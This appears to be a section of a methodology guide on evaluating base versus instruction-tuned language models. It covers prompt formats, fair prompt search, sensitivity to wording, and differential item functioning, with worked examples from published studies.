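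They ran both kinds of model in plain text and in the tuned model's chat template, which allowed three comparisons:

| Base model's format | Tuned model's format | Base wins for each tuned win |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Chat | 9.7 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 5.0 |
| Chat | Chat | 5.3 |

Base models won in all three comparisons, so the choice of format does not explain their lead, though it may explain part of its size. The two shared formats gave almost the same ratio, which suggests that format and model type interact little, yet the ratio in native formats was about twice as high. This pattern would arise if plain text works better for both kinds of model on this task, because the native comparison would then give base models the better format. However, the ratios may be based on different pairs of models, because the researchers excluded a pair from a game if either model put less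 than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if neither model's predictions correlated with human choices above 0.3.

The results also varied by task when the format stayed the same. Tuned models won 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round of bargaining, 57 of 71 on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. From the second round of bargaining onward, base models won 82 of 86. If the template simply hampered tuned models, it should have hurt them in those first three cases too. Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to tuning, which they think pushes predictions towards what people ought to do and away from what they do after a history of bluffing and retaliation. Later rounds also have longer prompts, so tuned models may have a weakness that appears only in long chat prompts.

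The wording of the prompt mattered more than the template. The researchers tried 14 wordings, including the original, and only ten gave enough usable data. With those ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, even when the prompt asked for a selfish or an expert player. Two of the failed wordings replaced the structured ending with looser text, and the probability that base models gave to the allowed answers fell from about 90% to under 10%. The finding therefore applies only to wordings that base models can complete. An evaluator who tried only one of the failed wordings might have concluded that base models cannot predict people.

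*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) also tested every model in every format. The study used base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in four sizes, with 5,120 response pairs from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is marked as better. A model scored a point when it gave the better response a higher average log-probability per token.

| Size | Tuned minus base, plain text | Tuned minus base, chat | Interaction |
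|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5B | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3B | +3.0 | +8.3 | 5.2 |
| 7B | +4.4 | +4.6 | 0.2 |

The tuned model led at every size in both formats. Li gives bootstrap intervals only for the plain-text scores, and these are about ±1.3 points. If the chat scores are equally precise, each interaction has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so only the interaction at 3B is clearly different from zero.

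The order was less stable between models of different sizes. In plain text, the 7B base model finished a negligible 0.3 points ahead of the tuned 3B model, but in chat, the tuned 3B model finished 3.9 points ahead. The prompt format could therefore affect someone's choice between a small tuned model and a larger base model.

The results also depended on the statistic. Li measured how strongly each model favoured the better response, as a difference in average log-probability. At 7B, the tuned model's lead on this measure rose from 0.15 in plain text to 0.47 in chat format, although its lead in the share of correctly ordered pairs barely changed. This suggests that a format can greatly change a model's apparent confidence with little effect on its choices.

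The chat template changed none of the base models' scores in Li's study by more than 0.7 points, whereas Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish. The two studies used different generations of Qwen, but the task may matter too. Li only had the models score finished responses, and unfamiliar markers probably disrupt scoring less than writing a response.

### When worked examples change the order

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that one part of the format, the number of worked examples, could change which model scored higher. They tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with no examples and with eight. All prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts was right.

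| Model | Tuned minus base, zero-shot | Tuned minus base, eight examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | 4.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | 25.4 |
| Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | 29.2 |

The gap between the base and tuned versions changed sign for the three Qwen3 models, mostly because the tuned versions' scores changed. With eight examples, the tuned Qwen3-8B rose from 67.9% to 96.1%, while its base version fell from 97.7% to 93.0%. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns.

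Other differences in how the researchers tested the two kinds of model make the zero-shot gaps hard to interpret. They started each base model's 20 attempts from different first tokens, which produces varied answers, but sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical. The base models therefore had close to 20 tries, while the tuned models had close to one. For marking, a small language model extracted the final answer from a base model's output, whereas a tuned model had to put its answer into a set data format.

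These differences were present with and without examples, so they distort the individual gaps more than the change between them. They may not cancel completely, because worked examples could have helped the tuned models lay out their answers, and the base models did not need that help. The study is good evidence that the number of examples can reverse a ranking, but weak evidence that base models reason better.

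The effect of examples also varied between tests. On MedCalc, a test of about 1,000 clinical calculations, the tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 led its base version by 2.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 4.2 with one. On GSM8K, the gap moved in the opposite direction. The MedCalc figures need caution because some rows may be copies. All eight base models have identical scores with and without the instruction to reason step by step, and one base model's results with no examples match another's with one example in every category.

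The choice of automatic grader affected scores as much as some format changes did. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B trailed its base version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. The graders differed in which typeset versions of the same answer they marked correct. Evaluators can test the marking rule as another factor without new runs by regrading saved answers.

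### With and without the template

Tuned models do not always do better with their own template. In a trial for *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, described in the first section, six tuned models were less accurate on mathematics questions when given their template. The trial included no base models, so it cannot show whether the template affects base and tuned models differently. It also limited responses to 50 tokens. A chat template may encourage a model to explain itself first, in which case the limit could cut it off before it answers. If that is the cause, a longer limit should remove most of the loss.

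The same researchers also found a case where fixing the format of answers looked like an improvement in ability. They retested Polar, a system that tries to improve a model's answers by skipping or repeating some of its layers. With the original prompt, Polar's learned selector improved accuracy only where the prompt had led models to format their answers incorrectly. When they used a prompt that prevented this, the selector's first choice was always to run the layers in their normal order, which left accuracy unchanged.

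Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM DNA* that leaving out the chat template improved a comparison across models. To detect whether one model descends from another, they gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, turned the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, and trained a classifier to recognise related pairs. Without the template, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the software that summarised the answers. The largest gain was from 93.2% to 95.8%.

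Wu and colleagues suggest that plain text gives a fairer comparison between tuned and base models. Their evidence is thin, because each test set held only about 33 pairs, so one pair changed the score by 3 points. They were also doing something unusual, identifying which models are related. A shared format helps with this by removing a superficial difference between a tuned model and its parent, but that does not show that plain text is fairer for measuring ability. Even prompts made of random words identified related models about as well as real questions did, with 94.9% accuracy against 91.9%.

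### Ranking statements and answering questions

A crossed design can also vary the way evaluators obtain an answer. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* compares two methods on 95 models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, with 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. In the prompting method, the model saw the question and the options and wrote its choice. In the ranking method, the researchers turned each option into a statement, such as "The gas that plants take in during photosynthesis is carbon dioxide", and gave the model each statement separately. The model's answer was the statement with the lowest perplexity:

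perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size, while accuracy from ranking statements rose slowly and stayed within a fairly narrow range. Small models often scored higher with ranking, and large models scored much higher with prompting. Instruction tuning hardly changed the ranking results, but it lowered the model size at which prompting gave higher accuracy. An evaluator would therefore conclude that tuning helps a lot if they used prompting, but barely if they used ranking.

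To check whether the use of probabilities was responsible, the researchers scored 51 models by the probability they gave each option, with the question and the full list of options in the prompt. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted answers did, and the difference in slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). The important factor therefore seems to be whether the prompt lists the options for the model to choose from. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.54), so individual models could still rank differently under the two methods.

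The researchers interpret the results to mean that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn what it has learned into a choice, and adds less to its knowledge. The results fit that interpretation, but ranking statements by perplexity does not measure knowledge alone. Perplexity also reflects how common a phrase is, and the gap between a model's two most probable statements was usually close to zero. The method barely distinguishes small models from very large ones, which surely differ in how many facts they have learned, so it could also miss knowledge gained in tuning.

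In this study, even tiny changes to the prompt affected some models differently from others. In early trials, several base models performed poorly when the prompt ended with a space after the final colon, often ending their output immediately, while the tuned models were unaffected. The researchers removed the space, but an evaluator who had left it in might have concluded that the base models lacked the relevant knowledge.

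### When the interaction is small enough to ignore

Two models rank in the same order in both formats as long as the interaction is smaller than twice the average gap. This is because the gap is the average minus half the interaction in one format, and the average plus half the interaction in the other. In the invented example, the average gap is 9 points and the interaction is 26, more than twice as large, so the order reverses. For Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, the average gap is 18.3 points and the interaction is 28.8, less than twice as large, so the base model stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 33 points to 4.

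A claim about the size of the gap needs a stricter test. Before running anything, the evaluator should set a tolerance, the largest interaction that would not change the decision that depends on the result. The interaction can be ignored if its whole interval lies within that tolerance. A non-significant result is not enough, because a test with few questions can easily miss a large interaction. With accuracies like those in the invented example and a tolerance of 4 points, this could take more than 2,000 questions, even if the true interaction were zero.

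The conclusion applies only to the formats tested. Results may be the same under two sets of role markers but differ when the task itself changes, such as when a cloze test is rewritten as multiple choice.

### What to conclude when the order reverses

Showing that the models' order reverses requires both gaps to be clearly different from zero, with opposite signs. A large interaction alone is not enough. In the invented example, the tuned model's 4-point deficit in completion format has a margin of error of about 6 points with 500 questions, so the models might be level in that format. Establishing the deficit would take roughly 1,150 questions. By the same rough calculation, Qwen3-8B's reversal is the only clear one of the three on GSM8K.

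Converting accuracy to log odds can make a small interaction disappear, but it never changes which of two scores is higher, so a clear reversal is not an artefact of the scale.

Evaluators should then read the outputs and count wrong answers separately from answers that are cut off, unreadable or in the wrong format. If most of the reversal comes from these unusable answers, they can fix the prompt or the marking rule and run the test again. They should make the same fixes for every model, since fixing only the lower-scoring model's prompt would bias the comparison in its favor.

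If the reversal remains, neither model is better in general, and averaging over the formats would hide that. The evaluator should use the scores that fit the claim the comparison was meant to support. A report not meant for a single use should give both results and name the format for each, as in "the tuned model leads by 22 points in chat and trails by 4 in plain text".

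## Choosing a prompt for each model, or averaging over many

Testing every model in every format shows whether the format matters, but the wording used within each format can also favour one model. To keep a single prompt from deciding the result, evaluators can search for the best prompt for each model, which suits claims about the best each model can do. They can instead average each model's scores over many prompts, which suits claims about what users get when nobody has tuned the prompt.

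### How to search for prompts fairly

A fair search gives every model the same chances, and it uses separate questions for choosing a prompt and for scoring it:

1. Write one list of candidate prompts. Include any prompt that a developer recommends for its own model, and try it on the other models as well.
2. Divide the questions into a validation set and a test set before running anything.
3. Run every model with every candidate on the validation set, using the same limit on answer length and the same marking rule.
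4. For each model, keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Run each model on the test set with its chosen prompt. Subtract one model's result from the other's on each question, then resample the questions to get an interval for the average difference.

This interval treats the chosen prompts as fixed, but a different validation set might have led to different prompts. To include that uncertainty, an evaluator has to resample the validation questions and choose the prompts again each time.

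The test set has to be separate because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that every candidate prompt is equally good and gives a true accuracy of 60%. If the candidates' results were independent, the best observed score would exceed 60% by about this many points:

| Questions | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
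| 2,000 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The real excess is smaller, because a hard question tends to be hard under every prompt. But going by the table, a company that tries 100 prompts on its own model and 10 on a rival's, and reports each model's best score on the same 500 questions, could gain up to about 2 points over the rival from luck alone.

Testing on fresh questions removes the advantage that a longer search gets from luck, but a longer search still has a better chance of finding a prompt that really works well. The search budget therefore has to be equal for every model even when the test set is separate.

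### Ten medical models and their parents

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) used a search of this kind to check whether medical training helps. They compared each of ten medical language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general model it came from. They call the general models "base models", but several were already instruction-tuned, so "parent" is clearer here. Most of the medical models were trained on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Some developers of the medical models had never compared them with their parents, and none had tested whether the improvements were statistically significant.

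The researchers generated ten random formats by varying the headers, punctuation, spacing and option labels, and added one they wrote by hand. For tests with three worked examples, they also drew ten sets of examples, which made 110 combinations of format and example set. They tested each model with these prompts on up to 500 validation questions. For instruction-tuned models, they placed the questions and answers inside the model's conversation format. Each combination took 5 to 15 minutes, so testing all 110 took roughly 9 to 27 hours for each model and dataset.

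The medical model won a comparison only if its test accuracy was higher and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The tests covered medical knowledge, mostly through exam questions, and comprehension of clinical notes. In a further experiment, described below, the researchers fine-tuned both models before testing them.

| Test | Preparation | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
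|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The knowledge results cover seven of the ten models, because the developers of the other three had trained them on these question sets. The 9.0% is 8 wins in 89 comparisons. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce about two wins in 89 comparisons.

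They then repeated the analysis less strictly, choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model, giving its parent the same prompt, and counting any higher score as a win. The medical models now won 74.2% of the zero-shot knowledge comparisons and 60.0% of those on clinical notes. For two medical models that also read images, the win rate rose too, from 6.3% to 62.5%.

### Separating the prompt from the missing test

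The rise from 9.0% to 74.2% came from changing both how prompts were chosen and what counted as a win. Results for Clinical-Camel-70B show how much the choice of prompt alone can matter. In comparisons with three examples and the statistical test, it beat its parent on none of 11 knowledge datasets and lost on four when each model's prompt was chosen separately. When the parent had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt, Clinical-Camel won on six (54.5%) and lost on none.

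The prompts that caused this reversal looked almost the same. On one set of clinical questions, the two models' best prompts gave the same instruction and laid out the options in the same way. Clinical-Camel's put "Question" between double asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while its parent's put three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The worked examples could also differ.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with seven of the models, gives results for both ways of choosing prompts with the statistical test kept in place. Six models have zero-shot figures for both. With separate prompts, the medical models won 5 of 78 comparisons (about 6%) and lost 30. With the prompt chosen for the medical model, they won 29 (about 37%) and lost 11. Dropping the test as well brought the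 average win rate for all seven models to 70.5%, so the shared prompt and the missing test each account for roughly half of the inflation.

BioMistral-7B complicates this account. It was the only medical model that won more knowledge comparisons than it lost both with and without examples. With three examples and separate prompts, it beat its parent on 6 of 13 datasets. When the parent used BioMistral's prompt, all 13 comparisons became ties. The parent did better with BioMistral's prompt than with its own, although a prompt chosen for the medical model should, if anything, lower the parent's scores.

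The likely reason is that the parent was never tested with BioMistral's prompt format. Jeong and colleagues tested BioMistral only with the format its developers recommended, which ends with an opening bracket so that the model only has to fill in the letter. The rules that generated the parent's candidate prompts could not produce that ending. The six wins may therefore reflect a better prompt rather than better medical knowledge, which is why step 1 above puts every developer's recommended prompt on the shared list.

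Small validation sets also weakened the search. Nine of the 13 knowledge datasets came from MMLU and had between 11 and 33 validation questions. With 11 questions, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 9 points, so chance partly determines which of the 110 combinations scores best. The separate test set keeps this from inflating the reported scores, but some models probably ended up with mediocre prompts.

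A tie also doesn't show that two models are equal. The smallest MMLU test set had 100 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on 30 of them, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 11 points, so a real gain of 5 points would usually count as a tie.

### What prompt selection left unresolved

Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. In the main analysis, a model had to write out its answer, and the software marked the answer wrong if it matched more than one option. When Jeong and colleagues instead took the most probable option letter as the answer, losses on zero-shot medical knowledge fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. The prompt search had not found prompts that led every model to answer in a form the software could mark.

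A prompt search can also fail because none of the candidates suits the model. On clinical notes, with no examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat its parent, Llama-2-70B, on seven of eight datasets, and Med42-v1-70B beat the same parent on six. Llama-2-70B is a true base model, while the two medical models were trained partly on conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that these wins may overstate the benefit of medical training, because a base model may not reliably give a usable answer to a question without examples.

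Only three of the clinical-note datasets had notes short enough to leave room for three examples in the prompt. On those three, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on two, while Med42-v1-70B still won on two. These results suggest that Clinical-Camel's zero-shot lead depended more on familiarity with answering questions than Med42's did.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained both models in each pair on a dataset's training questions before testing them. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and chose each model's settings from the same 15 combinations. After fine-tuning, the medical models won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none, though their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, nine in ten comparisons were ties. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which had lost 84.6% of its zero-shot knowledge comparisons, won three of four after fine-tuning.

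These results suggest that the models had learned something from the medical text that prompting did not bring out. Train-before-test is based on the same idea. However, the fine-tuning experiment left out the nine small MMLU datasets, and the remaining test sets had between 500 and 4,183 questions. Larger test sets can make smaller differences detectable, so part of the rise from 9.0% to 53.8% may be due to the change of datasets.

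The newest parents in the study are Llama 3 models from 2024, so the win rates are weak evidence about the medical models of 2026. A newer general model may already have most of the knowledge that medical training would add, or it may gain more from that training. Prompts may also matter less when parent and offspring are both tuned for conversation, as with the finance models that Caillaut and colleagues trained. Separate prompt searches for each model in newer pairs would show whether this is so.

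### Averaging over many wordings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much a ranking of models depends on the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 240 wordings for each of ten simple language tasks and 175 for each of 15 harder ones. They tested up to 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 questions with every wording.

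The wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks. In one case, two Alpaca models were among the best with one instruction and came last with another. Changing a single word could raise one model's score and lower a related model's. When an instruction asked for a word that "lacks" a certain letter instead of one that "excludes" it, the average score fell by 28 points for Flan-T5-large and rose by 46 for the larger Flan-T5-XL.

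Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to summarise such results. The maximum is the score with the model's best wording, which matters to a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product. The average over all wordings shows how well the model copes with instructions that nobody has tuned for it. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

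On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 across prompt wordings, which gives a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 0.55 with every wording would have a combined score of 0.55.

The ranking depended on whether models were compared by their best score or their average. On the simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA were competitive with models built on T5, an older Google model, when each used its best wording. The LLaMA models fell behind on the average because many wordings gave them scores close to zero. As described earlier, the best score from 240 wordings on 100 questions is partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the winning prompt on new questions.

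### How many formats and how many questions

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide whether to add formats or questions. A useful way to decide is to split the variation in the results into parts:

result = overall average + model + format + item + (model × format) + (model × item) + (format × item) + remainder

Here, an item is a test question, and each term in brackets is an interaction. The model × item term, for instance, reflects questions that are unusually easy for one model. If two models answer the same questions in the same formats, every term that does not involve the model cancels when the evaluator subtracts their scores. The variance of the difference is then

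2 × [V(model × format) / F + V(model × item) / N + V(remainder) / R]

where V is the variance of each term, F the number of formats, N the number of questions and R the number of runs per model.

More questions shrink the last two terms but leave the first untouched. Suppose the model × format effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that V(model × item) is 0.05 and V(remainder) is 0.10 for answers scored 0 or 1. These invented values give the following standard errors for the difference between two models:

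| Design | Runs per model | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions in one format | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 questions in one format | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 questions divided among ten formats | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 questions, each in all ten formats | 10,000 | 1.7 |

Asking ten times as many questions in one format barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 1,000 questions among ten formats halves it without any extra model runs, as long as both models get each question in the same format. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar shortcut for four OpenAI models that were expensive to run. They picked a random wording for each question and repeated the whole test 20 times.

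An average hides how much a model's scores vary between prompts. PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the whole range of scores without running every question with every prompt. It runs a sample of the combinations and fits a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how well the prompt works and how hard the question is:

log odds of a correct answer = prompt effect − question difficulty

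The fitted values fill in the combinations that nobody ran. In tests on MMLU, Polo and colleagues could estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with about as much computation as running the benchmark twice. The basic equation assumes that a good prompt helps equally on all questions, so it can miss the effect of a prompt that helps only on long questions or only in one subject. Adding information about the prompts and questions to the equation can reduce this problem.

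### Which models are most sensitive to the prompt

Accuracy gives an incomplete picture of sensitivity, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without any change in its score. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index based on probabilities instead. They give a model several versions of the same request and collect its answer to each. They then calculate how probable each answer would have been under the other versions:

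sensitivity = average over pairs of prompts i and j of |log P(answer j | prompt i) − log P(answer j | prompt j)| / tokens in answer j

A value of 0 means the probabilities stay the same when the prompt changes, and 1.1 means the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about three.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They varied the template (the prompt's layout) for multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the wording of open-ended requests. The prompts included no worked examples.

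| Model | New template, multiple choice: base | Tuned | New wording, open-ended: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Tuning made three of the four models somewhat less sensitive to the template on multiple-choice questions, but all four tuned models were more sensitive than their base versions to the wording of open-ended requests. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a tuned model needs fewer prompts for a stable average.

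Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity to the template in most cases, but by very different amounts. The base Mistral model's sensitivity fell from 1.22 to 0.20, while the tuned version's only fell from 1.46 to 1.39. For Llama 2, sensitivity fell by more than half in both versions. With one example in the prompt, an evaluator would need to sample many more templates for the tuned Mistral model than for the base model to get equally precise averages.

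The index measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence every time scores a perfect 0. An evaluator can use the index to find where more prompts are needed, but not to correct a difference in accuracy.

### Sensitivity in newer models

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. This is the best-known figure on prompt format, but it was the most extreme case they found, and the model is now several generations old.

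In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied capital letters, punctuation, spacing and option labels in prompts with two worked examples, and measured the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst formats. Averaged over ten tasks, the gap was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Even for the two large models, the gap reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

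These averages are not directly comparable with the 76-point maximum, but they suggest that punctuation now matters much less for large models. Bigger changes to the prompt may still have large effects. In the study by Munjal and colleagues, worked examples changed the gap between the base and tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 by 25 points, though uneven test conditions may explain part of that change. Seleznyov and colleagues did not compare large base models with their tuned versions, so their results do not show whether the remaining sensitivity favours either kind.

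The scoring method also affects how much results vary with prompt format. Across 52 tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues compared answers that smaller models wrote out with answers chosen by ranking the options' probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with ranking. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the question may therefore be difficulty producing an answer in the expected form. An evaluator can check this before starting a long prompt search.

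Seleznyov and colleagues also tried combining a model's answers across formats. Averaging the probabilities from several formats often lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the result. Majority voting worked better and reduced the gap in 19 of 20 cases for the two large models. But the voting result describes a system that prompts the model several times with the same question, so it supports a claim about deployment only if the product works that way.

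### When the pool of prompts favours one kind of model

Averaging removes the effect of format only if the prompts in the pool suit the models equally well overall. In the invented example from the previous section, the tuned model trailed the base model by 4 points in completion format and led by 22 in chat format. If a share *p* of the prompts in the pool use chat format, the average lead of the tuned model is

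lead = −4 + 26 × *p*

The base model leads by 1.4 points when one prompt in ten uses chat format, and the tuned model leads by 19.4 when nine in ten do. The models would appear level if about 15% of the prompts used chat format. Drawing more prompts from the same pool narrows the interval around the average but does not correct the skew.

A less obvious skew can arise when the templates in a pool resemble those a model was tuned on. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and prompt templates. On MMLU, its sensitivity to the template was 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the official chat version. Similarity to FLAN's templates may partly explain why T5-based models did well on average in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, which included models tuned on FLAN.

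All the models in the main part of that study were instruction-tuned, and every prompt was an instruction. The same prompts would probably put base models at a disadvantage, however many wordings were included. Evaluators who compare base and tuned models can keep this disadvantage visible by averaging scores within each kind of format and reporting those averages separately. If they need a single figure, they should decide how much weight to give each kind of format before testing, based on the intended use. For example, a test of chat assistants could give plain-text prompts no weight.

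Studies that average over prompts also need a rule for wordings that fail to get any valid answers from a base model. Some wordings can do this, as four of the 14 did in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Counting them as zero lowers the base model's average, while dropping them leaves a set of prompts selected to suit that model. Reporting the average both ways shows how much the rule affects the result.

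### Taking the better of two scoring methods

OLMES, a testing standard that Gu and colleagues at Ai2 introduced in 2024, applies per-model selection with only two formats. It scores each model on multiple-choice tasks both by the letter the model picks and by cloze scoring, then uses the better score for each task. The standard also sets other details, including the worked examples and how to adjust for option length.

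The OLMES rule uses each model's better score because weaker base models often cannot match letters to options. These models score close to chance with letters, even when cloze scoring shows that they have learned some of the answers. Stronger models tend to do better with letters. Suppose a weak model scores 27% with letters and 45% with cloze scoring, while a strong model scores 80% and 62%. The gap is 53 points if both use letters, 17 if both use cloze scoring, and 35 under the OLMES rule.

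That figure compares the models using the method that suits each one, but only the letter method shows a model all the options together, which lets it rule some out. Part of the 35-point gap may therefore come from the strong model having seen the options, so evaluators should publish both scores for each model, not just the better one.

Choosing between letter and cloze scoring also does not change the rest of the prompt. If both versions are plain text, the choice does not help a tuned model that needs its chat template, and an evaluator would have to add versions that use the template.

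OLMES chooses between the two methods on the same questions it uses to report scores, so luck inflates the scores slightly. The effect is small because there are only two methods to choose from. If both were equally good for a model with 60% accuracy, picking the higher score on 1,000 questions would raise the result by less than 1 point on average.

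## Checking item by item whether the test works alike for all models

A test can suit two groups of models equally well overall and still contain questions that suit one group better. In a letter-scored test, for example, a question with ten options may give base models more trouble than tuned models of the same ability. Total scores don't reveal such questions, whichever prompts the evaluator chose or averaged over, but differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can. The evaluator matches models on overall ability and then compares how often each group answers each question correctly.

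The analysis needs a table with one row per model and one column per item, filled with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a group label for every model. All models should take the test in the same format with the same tools. In tests of AI agents, a row often stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the agent's steps. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the estimated ability then partly reflects the scaffold. Some tables have gaps because evaluators ran different models on different items. Filling a gap with 0 would count a missing answer as a failure and could make DIF appear where there is none.

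Test developers use "focal group" for the group that may be at a disadvantage and "reference group" for the other. In the examples below, base models are the focal group and instruction-tuned models are the reference group.

### A difference between groups is not yet DIF

One group can pass an item more often simply because it contains more able models. In this invented example, each group has 60 models, divided into three bands by total score:

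| Ability band | Tuned models that pass | Base models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Middle | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| High | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The tuned models lead by 20 points overall, but within each band the two groups pass at the same rate (20%, 50% and 80%), so the item has no DIF. The whole gap comes from the larger number of tuned models in the high band.

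The raw gap between two groups on an item can be a poor guide to whether the item works alike for both. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one item the male students led by 7.6 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after matching on total score. On another the female students led by only 3.1 points, but the difference after matching was large enough to flag.

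### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform when an item favours the same group at every level of ability. It is non-uniform when the item separates able from less able takers more sharply in one group than in the other, so that the size of the advantage, and often its direction, depends on ability. Briggs draws a pair of curves for each kind. At three levels of ability, with 0 as the average, his curves give these chances of a correct answer:

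| Ability | Uniform: reference | Uniform: focal | Non-uniform: reference | Non-uniform: focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 92% | 81% | 95% | 77% |

An answer format could produce non-uniform DIF in language models. If an item requires matching letters to options, weak models may guess whether or not they are tuned, so tuned models may do better only among stronger models. A method that averages over ability levels can miss DIF that changes direction, because the opposing advantages cancel out.

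### The Mantel-Haenszel test, worked through

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the most widely used method that does without a full statistical model of ability. It compares the groups' odds of passing within each ability band and combines the bands into one figure, the common odds ratio:

α = Σ (R₁ × F₀ / n) ÷ Σ (F₁ × R₀ / n)

In each band, R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference models that pass and fail the item, F₁ and F₀ are the corresponding numbers of focal models, and n is the total number of models. Σ sums over the bands. A value of 1 means no uniform DIF.

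Take an invented item with 20 models per group in each band:

| Ability band | Tuned: pass | Tuned: fail | Base: pass | Base: fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 2.43 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 2.79 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 3.05 |

Each band has 40 models, so the calculation is

α = [(6×17 + 12×13 + 17×7) / 40] ÷ [(3×14 + 7×8 + 13×3) / 40] = 9.425 / 3.425 ≈ 2.75

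At equal ability, a tuned model's odds of passing are about 2.75 times a base model's. The raw gap, 35 passes against 23, is 20 percentage points, the same as for the item without DIF.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to a scale that is symmetric around zero:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(2.75) ≈ −2.4

A negative value means that the item is harder for the focal group than for equally able members of the reference group.

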